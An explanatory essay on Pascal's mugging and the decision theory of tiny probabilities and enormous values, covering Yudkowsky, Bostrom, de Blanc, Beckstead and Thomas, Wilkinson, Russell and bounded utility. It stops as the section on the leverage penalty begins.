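# Pascal's mugging and small probabilities of catastrophe: reasoning about estimates between 1% and 10%

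## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when one does not know what will happen. A stranger with no weapon and no proof makes an enormous promise or threat and asks for a small sum of money. His victim thinks the story is almost certainly false. Yet if the promised reward or threatened harm is large enough, the standard way of weighing uncertain outcomes favours paying him, which most people find absurd. The writer and artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it as a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The name alludes to Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for belief in God that relies on an infinite reward, whereas the mugger's promises and threats are finite.

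### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair has a credence of 50% that it will land heads.

The prior probability of a claim is the credence held before seeing the evidence. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Suppose one coin in a jar of 100 has heads on both sides, and a coin drawn at random lands heads seven times in a row. A two-headed coin would always do this, while a fair coin would have a 1 in 128 chance, so the likelihood ratio is 128. The odds that the coin is two-headed therefore rise from 1:99 to 128:99, a probability of about 56%.

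A very small prior therefore doesn't rule out belief. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of flipping a coin 20 times and writing down the result. That exact sequence had a probability of 1 in 1,048,576 beforehand, but anyone who watched the flips has no trouble believing it occurred.

Decisions also depend on how good the outcomes are. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. If a person cares only about happy days, and thinks two of them twice as good as one, the utilities are 2 and 1. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers mostly call this sum "expected utility". Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, offer a bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Its expected value, a weighted average of the two payoffs, is 0.5 × 10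 + 0.5 × (−1) = $4.50. Declining has an expected value of $0, so a person who values each dollar equally should take the bet.

The mugger relies only on the fact that, in an expected value calculation, a large enough payoff can make up for any nonzero probability, however small. One chance in 1,000 of winning $4,500 has the same expected value as the coin bet, and so does one chance in a million of winning $4.5 million.

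### The wager and its infinities

Blaise Pascal argued that one should wager on God, by believing or trying to believe, because of what one stands to gain. Alan Hájek sets out the argument in modern terms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. If God exists, wagering on God brings an infinite reward; every other outcome has a finite value. Let p be the probability one assigns to God's existence and f the value of having wagered if God does not exist. Wagering then has the expected value p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f, which is infinite for any p above zero, while not wagering has a finite expected value. By this argument, even someone who thinks God almost certainly does not exist should wager.

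Several well-known objections arise because the reward is infinite. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has the same expected value as wagering outright. Hájek points out that going out for a hamburger does too, given some slight chance of ending up a believer anyway. Infinite rewards also violate the continuity axiom of standard decision theory, which requires that some gamble between the best and the worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one. No gamble between salvation and nothing is worth exactly one dollar, because any chance of salvation is worth more and a zero chance is worth less. And if several rival gods each offer an infinite reward, wagering on any of them has the same expected value.

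A huge but finite reward avoids these problems. If salvation is worth 10³⁰ happy days, tossing a coin for it is worth half as much as wagering outright, some minute chance of it is worth exactly a dollar, and rival gods tie only if their probabilities and rewards happen to balance. The argument remains nearly as persuasive. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal has finitely many readers, so one of them has the lowest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward would make the wager worthwhile even for that reader. Anyone who rejected the wager only because of its infinities needs another reason to refuse the mugger.

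### The case of 2007

Yudkowsky's version starts from a formal account of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, represents each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the prior, so 20 extra bits cut it by a factor of about a million. The penalty depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs or how much memory it uses.

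That leaves a gap, because a short program can describe something immense. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one beneath. A few lines of code can define these numbers, but the observable universe doesn't contain enough matter to write out the last one in digits.

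In the story, a mugger asks for five dollars and threatens that, if refused, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix (that is, from a world in which ours is a computer simulation) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The listener finds this ridiculous. The claim is also more complex than it sounds in English, since a full description would have to include the outer world, its vast computer and the mugger's link to it. Its prior probability is therefore tiny, but the length of that description limits how tiny it can be. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Five dollars, or anything else on Earth, is negligible compared with that many expected deaths.

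The later essay uses smaller numbers to show where the penalty fails. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A hypothesis that takes more than 332 bits to state has a prior below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the expected number of lives saved is less than one, and it is reasonable to think a story about simulators needs at least 332 bits. If he instead offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would need roughly a googol bits to cancel the increase, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But he has changed only one word, so the story is barely longer than before.

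Readers of the original post objected that the man might kill the people even if he got the money, or spare them if he did not, so the two possibilities cancel. One reader replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, the possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match almost perfectly, and nobody has a reason to think they do. The objection does show how strange the decision is, because no human could estimate the tiny difference in probability that the decision depends on.

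Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. He worried that a program built to act on the calculation would pay, even though a person would dismiss the threat, unless the program had a rule for distrusting such results. He had no solution and asked philosophers for one.

### Pascal loses his wallet

In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and offers to bring him double the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. When Pascal declines, the mugger offers ten times the contents. Pascal puts the chance that such a man would keep his promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. The wallet holds 10 livres. Pascal can reasonably answer that even if he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving 100 livres, his chance of receiving 20,000 is much lower, because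 the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

So the mugger offers Pascal days of happy life instead of money, claiming to have magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension". Pascal has already agreed that he maximises expected utility, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that there is no limit to how much good happy days can add up to. He assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) to the man having magical powers, and one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to the man having them and also keeping any promise he makes, however extravagant.

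Suppose the 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) happy days has an expected value of one day, so he would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days, which have an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, a surplus of 99. Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

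When the mugger offered livres, Pascal lowered his credence as the promise grew. Once the mugger offered magic, Pascal assigned the same probability to every promise before hearing it. This let the mugger choose a payoff large enough to make the trade seem worthwhile. Philosophers call accepting such a trade recklessness or fanaticism, and contrast it with timidity, the view that no payoff can make up for some slight drops in probability.

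Hájek and Jackson extend the story. A stranger in a stadium crowd who has never spoken to Pascal also has some tiny probability of being a benevolent magician. By the same reasoning, Pascal should offer him the wallet, and then do the same with the next stranger. He should presumably also allow for magicians who repay gifts with ages of misery, which makes it hard to see how he could work out the expected value of giving at all.

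In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complains that the payoff in Bostrom's version, 10¹⁸ happy days, is too small. He would give less than 1 chance in 10¹⁸ that a random person is a lord of the Matrix, and at that credence the offer is not worth the wallet. In terms of program length, 10¹⁸ is about 2⁶⁰, so any hypothesis longer than 60 bits has a low enough prior to justify refusing. Only a payoff built by exponentiating at least twice, such as a googolplex, outweighs the complexity penalty. He also regrets that people now use the name for any appeal with high stakes, whatever the odds. His complaint about the payoff seems right as a point about where the problem came from, but it does not rescue Bostrom's Pascal, who gave odds of one in 10 quadrillion to every promise, even a googolplex of days. Pascal is caught because he fixed his credence in advance, while the 2007 post was about a rule for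 setting credences under which they cannot shrink as fast as the payoffs grow.

### When the sum has no total

A worse difficulty than losing five dollars is that an option's expected value may have no total. To find it, one must add up the option's value on every hypothesis one gives some credence, and there may be infinitely many. Some infinite sums have a total, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1, but others do not. In the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each flip: $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the expected value, so it grows without limit. Yet Hájek and Jackson think that most people would not pay more than $20 to play.

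The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a very general kind of reasoner is always in this position. His agent faces an unknown environment, which returns an output for each input the agent tries. The agent gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen. These probabilities may be small, but they must stay above some positive computable function, as Solomonoff's do. If the agent's utility function is also computable, its expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded, meaning that there is a limit no outcome's utility can pass.

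The proof makes the mugger's trick systematic. It starts with an input the agent has not yet tried and an ordered list of all computer programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. B is related to the fast-growing "Busy Beaver" numbers, and it infinitely often exceeds any function that a computer can calculate. For each program that produces a number, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with all the agent's evidence but predicts that the untried input will lead to an outcome whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large in size as that number. The probabilities of these hypotheses can fall no faster than some function that a computer can calculate. Infinitely many of the hypotheses therefore have a utility at least as large in size as 1 divided by their probability. Each of these adds a term of size at least 1 to the expected utility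 sum, so the sum cannot settle on a total.

This proof does not involve a mugger. For such an agent, the expected values of paying, refusing and even eating lunch are all undefined, so the rule of choosing the highest expected value does not lead to any choice, not even the absurd one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he had failed to make this clear in his first post. He also explained why the same agent can still make predictions. No hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1, so increasingly complicated hypotheses add less and less to a forecast, but there is no limit to what they can add to an expected utility.

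How much this should trouble people is debatable. The theorem concerns an agent that considers every computable hypothesis, while a person who weighs six scenarios will always get a total. But that total depends on which scenarios they thought of, and adding one more outlandish scenario could change it drastically. A follow-up paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. De Blanc questions the paper's assumption that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, like a person who values the sight of their family but not the family itself. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest fix for the convergence problem.

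### From one in ten to one in 10¹⁸

Probabilities this small are hard to tell apart intuitively. The table compares some of them with familiar events and with the run of heads from a fair coin that has the closest probability. The last column gives the gain needed to offset a certain loss of 1, so that the gamble has an expected value of zero.

| Probability | A comparable event | Nearest run of heads | Gain that balances a cost of 1 |
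|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Guessing the last digit of a stranger's phone number | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | Guessing the last two digits | 7 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Guessing a random four-digit PIN at the first try | 13 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | Guessing a random six-digit passcode at the first try | 20 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | Nothing familiar; guessing three such passcodes in a row | 60 | 10¹⁸ |

Someone who tossed sixty coins every minute would wait about two trillion years, on average, to see them all land heads. The probability at which Pascal hands over his wallet is about that of tossing 53 heads in a row. A probability of 1% is 10¹⁶ times as large as the probability in the bottom row. At 1%, a gain of 100 times the cost is enough to balance it, so the promised gain doesn't have to be in the quadrillions.

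## Must a consistent theory either chase tiny chances or refuse tiny risks?

Rejecting expected value as a way of choosing would not free Pascal from the problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, derive much the same problem from far weaker assumptions. They prove that every theory for ranking gambles must accept one of three claims, all hard to believe.

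### The devil's 50,000 trades

A dying woman receives a ticket from God, good for one more year of happy life. There is no afterlife. The devil offers to swap her ticket for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², about 0.998, and keeps offering trades. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

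| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | About 10% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | About 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 2 in 10²² |

An hour and 50,000 trades later, she holds an almost worthless ticket, and she dies that night. Each trade looked excellent, but together they seem to have thrown away a year of life.

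Beckstead and Thomas turn the story into three general claims. In these claims, a payoff is an amount of some good, such as years of life or people saved, and whoever loses a gamble gets nothing.

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite payoff such that the tiny chance of it is better than the first payoff for sure.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop for which no finite increase in the payoff makes up.
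- Non-transitivity: there are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof starts by supposing that a theory is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a bigger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Suppose "slight" means a cut of 0.1%.

1. Start with any sure payoff, say 100 years, and choose any target probability, say one in a trillion.
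2. Cut the probability by 0.1%. Since the theory is not timid, some larger payoff makes the new gamble better than the old one.
3. Repeat. After 27,618 cuts the probability has fallen from certainty to one in a trillion.
4. Each gamble is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast payoff is better than 100 years for sure.

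Because the starting payoff and the target were arbitrary, the theory is reckless. The cuts don't have to get smaller and smaller in a way that keeps the probability above some floor, because Beckstead and Thomas require any definition of "slight" to cover at least a small interval on both sides of every probability. One cut can therefore reach any such floor, and the next can go below it.

These steps don't use expected value. Expected value theory is reckless if the value of payoffs has no ceiling, but so are many of its rivals. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, but it is also reckless unless utility has a ceiling. The usual ways of being timid are to set such a ceiling or to ignore very small probabilities.

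The same problem arises for losses, which matter more when the subject is catastrophe. A person who is reckless about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid any chance, however small, of a sufficiently longer ordeal. A person who is timid about losses would sometimes refuse to make a possible disaster enormously smaller if that made it slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this form of timidity even less plausible than timidity about gains. Still, a sacrifice made because of a small chance is not always foolish. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes Kayla, whose cough is almost certainly caused by an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and the cough might be COVID-19. She very probably disappoints her mother for nothing, but she may still be right to stay away. It is hard to say how far such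 reasoning can go.

Beckstead and Thomas do not explore non-transitivity at length, though they accept that their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously. Its obvious practical defect is that the woman could not use such a ranking to decide which of the devil's tickets to keep. If each ticket is better than the one before and the last is worse than the first, then for every ticket there is a better one.

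### What timidity costs

Refusing a slight extra risk seems sensible when someone already has an enormous prize, but less so when the prize was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that no number of lives at 9.9% would be better. But the organisers could change the raffle step by step. First they arrange for a win to save 10,000 lives, except that 1% of wins misfire and save only 999. Next a normal win saves 100,000 and a misfire saves 998. Each change makes a normal win save ten times as many lives, while a misfire, which has a 0.1% chance of happening, saves one fewer. After 1,000 changes a misfire saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. Anyone who approved of every change has to think that this is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

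The odder drawback concerns places nobody can affect. Francis illustrates it with two rescues in *Summary*, a short digest of the paper. Suppose act A would save n people with probability q. Act B would save N people with probability p, where N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q. B is plainly better. Meanwhile, in a distant galaxy, somebody else is trying to rescue n people, and that attempt succeeds in exactly the circumstances in which B would.

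| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 saved | n saved | 0 saved |
| Act B | N saved | 0 saved | 0 saved |
| The distant rescue | n saved | 0 saved | 0 saved |
| A with the distant rescue | n saved | n saved | 0 saved |
| B with the distant rescue | N + n saved | 0 saved | 0 saved |

Counting everyone, A now saves n people with probability p + q, and B saves N + n people with probability p. Since q is a trillionth of p, the drop from p + q to p is slight. A timid theory implies that in some case of this kind the larger payoff cannot make up for the drop, so B is no better than A. B would have been better if the stranger in the other galaxy had stayed at home, even though neither act affects what the stranger does.

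If value has a ceiling, then the better things have gone elsewhere, the closer the universe is to that ceiling and the less any local act can add. Beckstead and Thomas think it absurd that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could become trivial because remote galaxies flourished long ago. Giving less weight to faraway goods would not answer this objection, because it applies equally to unaffected people next door.

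### What recklessness costs

Suppose the St. Petersburg game pays in years of happy life, starting at 2 and doubling with each flip, and the player ranks gambles by expected years. A version that stops after 101 flips is worth 101 expected years, so it is better than a sure 100, and the full game is better still. The same reasoning shows that the full game is better than any finite number of sure years. Every prize the game can pay is finite, so the game is better than each of its own possible results.

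This conflicts with a rule that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance: if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better gamble. If two people hold tickets to separate St. Petersburg games, each would swap any prize they could win for the other's unplayed ticket. By the rule, each ticket is then better than the other, which is impossible.

Even if it rejects expected value, a reckless theory that accepts outcome-outcome dominance has to rank some gamble above every one of its outcomes. Outcome-outcome dominance is the only further assumption needed, and it requires that a gamble be at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. For any payoff x₀, recklessness guarantees a payoff x₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for sure, then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, and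 so on. These payoffs can be combined into a gamble with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on without end. The gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ with nothing otherwise, which is better than x₁. Likewise, its 1/8 chance of x₃ makes it better than x₂, and the same reasoning applies to every later payoff. A reckless theory therefore has to drop one of the two dominance rules, and outcome-outcome dominance is even harder to doubt than the other.

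The game also has the same problem as Pascal's infinite reward: a 50% chance of playing, or a game with doubled prizes, has the same infinite expected value. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, solves this with the hyperreals, a number system that contains many infinite numbers of different sizes. In this system, the game's endless sum of 1s equals a specific infinite number, ω. Doubling the prizes gives 2ω and a 50% chance gives ω/2, so the three can be ranked. Ord concludes that theorists who put a ceiling on utility to avoid infinite sums changed their values to solve a technical problem that has a technical solution. Ord's method is a good reply to the complaint about comparisons, but it does not restore prospect-outcome dominance, because ω is greater than any finite prize and the game still ranks above every one of its possible outcomes.

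Recklessness also brings back the infinite rewards that the mugger avoided. Suppose a reckless person prefers some tiny chance of a long but finite life to 100 years for sure. An infinite life is better than that finite one, so the same tiny chance of an infinite life must be better than the 100 years. The argument works for any sure finite payoff and any chance above zero. Beckstead and Thomas call the result infinity obsession. Given one more mild assumption, any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff is worth more than any finite good.

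In practice this might change less than it seems. A flourishing civilisation is probably better placed than a dead one to find infinite value, if there is any, so finite and infinite aims could recommend the same acts. The reasons would still be peculiar. The main argument against smoking would be that a longer life gives scientists more time to discover how to make the smoker's good infinite, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration. The two aims could also recommend different acts. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for infinite value anyway. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will keep looking unless they become completely certain of failure, even as they grow more certain of it.

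Some readers will decide that timidity is less bad than recklessness, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that this may not be enough to make them timid. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is true and handles that uncertainty using expected utility theory. Suppose also that she prefers one option to another whenever at least one of the theories she takes seriously ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions, with all weights positive. If even one of those functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, so a slight credence in recklessness makes her reckless. She could avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most likely, as some philosophers advise. Beckstead and Thomas accept that one may read the result as an objection to using expected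 utility theory for moral uncertainty.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Most philosophers treat a reckless, or fanatical, verdict as proof that a theory is wrong. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the verdict and argues that the alternatives are worse. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets against malaria, which by stipulation will save one life for certain, or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, and would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

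He admits that this seems wrong to almost everyone, himself included, but he doubts that people's instincts about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat a 1% chance as zero are poor judges of a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰. This evidence weakens the case against fanaticism but doesn't support fanaticism itself, because an instinct that is wrong about 1% could still be right about much smaller probabilities.

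Wilkinson begins his positive case with a version of the devil's trades, which he regards as his weakest argument because an opponent can simply refuse one of the trades. His next argument is that if one gamble is better than another, it seems it should stay better when every outcome in both becomes, say, ten times as valuable. If fanaticism is false, then at some small probability no prize, however large, makes a gamble better than some sure good, say 100 lives saved. Either that small chance of a large enough prize is better than a smaller sure good, such as one life saved, or it is not better than any sure good, however small. If it is better than one life saved, multiplying every outcome by 100 gives a choice between the same small chance of an even larger prize and a sure 100 lives saved, and the gamble is no longer better. The ranking has then changed with the scale, as it does when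 utility has a ceiling.

If the gamble is never better than even the smallest sure good, however large its prize, there must be a sudden break somewhere between its small probability and certainty. At that break are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower is better than any prize at the higher. A galaxy of happy lives at the lower probability would be no better than a biscuit at the higher. Ignoring chances below a threshold creates a break like this.

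Wilkinson relies most on an argument about the distant past. It uses a principle called stochastic dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Hardly anyone rejects this principle, and it allows great caution about risk. It does not by itself favour a long shot over a sure thing, because the sure thing is more likely to deliver at least a little value.

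Adding uncertainty about everything else in the world changes the result. Suppose a safe act adds 1 unit of value, and a risky act has a 1-in-1,000 chance of adding a million. The total value of the world also includes the past, about which people know little. Suppose the uncertainty about the past follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, with half its probability within 1,000 units of the middle. Each act raises the chance that the world's total reaches that middle value. The safe act helps only if the past falls short by 1 unit or less, which adds about 0.03 percentage points. The risky act helps only if it succeeds and the past falls short by up to a million units, which adds about 0.05 points. The risky act also comes out ahead at every other level, so it is better by stochastic dominance. For longer odds and larger gains, a wider curve gives the same result.

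So a person who rejects fanaticism can hold that a long shot is no better than a safe act when the two are considered alone, yet have to prefer the long shot because she is unsure how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilisation of about 3300 to 1300 BCE, which archaeologists understand less well. Suppose she could study it for years and learn exactly how much value it had contained. Suppose she also accepts that adding a known, fixed amount of past value to both options cannot change which is better. Then she already knows that, whatever she finds, she will judge the long shot no better than the safe act. Yet until she finishes the research, she must judge it strictly better. Wilkinson considers this plainly irrational and would sooner accept fanaticism. If she instead lets a fixed amount of past value change her ranking, her choices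 today depend on what happened in Egypt, which he thinks is worse.

### Russell's reply

Russell argues that the principles behind these arguments cannot support fanaticism, because in their general form they contradict fanaticism or other assumptions of the same arguments. He does not claim that fanaticism is false.

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the idea that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests this with three lotteries whose prizes are happy lives. W is a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives. X and Y also depend on one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results.

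| | Extra coin heads; W's first head on flip 1, 2, 3 | Extra coin tails; W's first head on flip 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |
| Two copies of W | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

Taken alone, X has a 1/2 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. W has the same chances of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it is better than X by stochastic dominance, and better than Y for the same reason. If one lottery is held here and another in a distant galaxy, separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and W there, which is better than X here and Y there. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

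It follows that separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true if only the number of happy lives matters. A fanatic who keeps stochastic dominance must admit that the choice between W and X can depend on which lottery is running in another galaxy, which was supposed to be the embarrassing feature of timidity. Beckstead and Thomas said they needed only to rule out dramatic failures of separability, and Russell confirms that a version of separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent and still leads to fanaticism. But he asks why anyone should believe the restricted version, when the obvious reason for it, that unaffected events are irrelevant, supports the general one equally well.

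The Indus Valley argument has a similar flaw. It relies on what Russell calls negative reflection, the principle that if an option would be no better whatever one learned, it is no better now. Suppose there are two independent games of the St. Petersburg type, and the second is better by stochastic dominance because its prizes are slightly larger. Whatever finite prize the second game turns out to give, a fanatic who learned the result would rather have the unplayed first game, and she knows this in advance. Negative reflection then implies that the second game is no better than the first, which contradicts stochastic dominance. So fanatics also make judgements that they know they would abandon on learning more. A weaker rule, which covers only questions with finitely many possible answers, is compatible with fanaticism and helps to support it when combined with other assumptions. Russell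 does not yet trust the arguments in either direction.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson responds by conceding that separability fails in general and defending it only for backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. Russell's lotteries depend on the same coin flips, so the restricted principle does not apply to them, whereas ancient Egypt is independent of most decisions people make now. To explain why the restriction is not ad hoc, Wilkinson appeals to a narrower version of reflection. Each possible discovery about Egypt leaves the same two options, with the same amount added to every outcome. Someone who prefers one option in every such case is making the same comparison each time, and should prefer that option overall. With the two St. Petersburg games, each result leaves a different comparison, so the narrower rule does not apply.

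This is an improvement, and it meets Russell's demand for a reason that does not prove too much. But, as Wilkinson acknowledges, the new principle and stochastic dominance together require almost every verdict of expected value theory, so they rule out ordinary caution about risk along with timidity. The argument is also unlikely to persuade someone who believes that the total value of the world has an upper limit, because she denies a step it needs, that adding the same amount to every outcome is harmless.

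### Which premise each side gives up

Russell uses "Compensation" to mean the assumption that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. If we keep transitivity and stochastic dominance, as Russell and Wilkinson both do, the main positions differ as follows.

| View | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism | Compensation; separability for independent backgrounds | Prospect-outcome dominance; general separability; negative reflection |
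| Separate ceilings on near and distant value | Separability; negative reflection | Compensation |
| One ceiling on total value | Compensation; negative reflection | Separability, even when one knows exactly what happened elsewhere |
| Stochastic dominance as the only rule for risk | Compensation | Separability; a ranking for many pairs of gambles |

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends the last of these. He holds that, without background uncertainty, a long shot at a vast prize is neither better nor worse than a modest sure good, so either choice is permissible. In that case, it seems one could refuse the mugger without endorsing timidity. Real decisions do involve background uncertainty, and Tarsney argues that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for stochastic dominance to favour many long shots, including some with odds of one in a billion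 and probably some with much longer odds.

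## Can the mugger be refused by limiting value or lowering the probability?

An expected value is a probability multiplied by a value, so someone who accepts the calculation but wants to refuse the mugger can dispute either number. They can deny that any outcome is valuable enough to outweigh such a small probability, or argue that the probability falls as fast as the promised value rises. Others accept both numbers but consider what else paying might do, such as attract more muggers or bring about the opposite of what the mugger promised.

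### A ceiling on value

Suppose Pascal values n happy days not at n but at

U(n) = L × n / (n + L),

where L is a limit that he can approach but never reach. If L is a trillion, 1,000 days are worth almost exactly 1,000, a trillion days are worth half a trillion, and no number of days is worth a full trillion. Keep the figures from Bostrom's story: a wallet worth one day, and one chance in 10¹⁶ that the mugger will deliver.

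| Days promised | Expected value with no limit | Expected value with a limit of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | Just under 0.0001 |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | Just under 0.0001 |
| A googolplex | Astronomical | Just under 0.0001 |

Raising the offer stops working because, near the limit, a larger offer adds almost no value. But Pascal is safe from every offer only if the limit L times his probability is less than the value of what he is asked to give up. Here, that requires a limit below 10¹⁶. With a limit of 10¹⁷, an offer of about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ days would be enough to get the wallet. Even with a limit of a trillion, a stranger whom Pascal believed at odds of one in a billion could still get him to give up nearly 1,000 happy days.

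There is some evidence that people's values do flatten out. One example is a choice between a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If value is proportional to numbers, the gamble is ten times better, yet taking it seems insane. The difficulty of imagining tiny probabilities can't explain this reaction, because 10% is not tiny. The reaction could still reflect caution about risk rather than a ceiling on value.

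Apart from the general costs of timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe, a ceiling on total value can favour options that are worse for everyone. Let the ceiling L be a trillion good lives, and suppose there are 10¹⁵ people who might each get a good life. Under the first plan, a single coin toss decides whether all of them do or none do. Under the second, a lottery gives good lives to exactly 40% of them. Each person would choose the first plan, which gives them a 50% chance instead of 40%. But with the ceiling, the first plan is worth about 0.50 trillion and the second about 0.998 trillion, because good lives for 40% of the people already bring the total close to L.

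Limiting value is even harder to defend for suffering. The mugger of 2007 made a threat, so a ceiling on value needs a matching floor, or he can switch from promises to threats and still get the money. Under the same formula, with a limit of a trillion, 10¹⁵ days of agony are already 99.9% as bad as anything can be, and 10¹⁸ days are only slightly worse. Someone with these values should therefore prefer a 99.8% chance of 10¹⁸ days to the certainty of 10¹⁵ days, accepting a near-certainty of a thousand times more suffering for a 0.2% chance of avoiding it altogether. Happiness might conceivably run out of new things to offer, but it is much harder to believe that a victim's pain matters less because a great many others are in pain too. Lowering the floor makes the problem appear only at larger numbers, but it also lets the mugger make threats large enough to work.

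### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability instead. He argued that few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of very many others, so a claim to be in that position should start with a low prior. Yudkowsky develops this idea in *Pascal's Muggle* and calls it a "leverage penalty".

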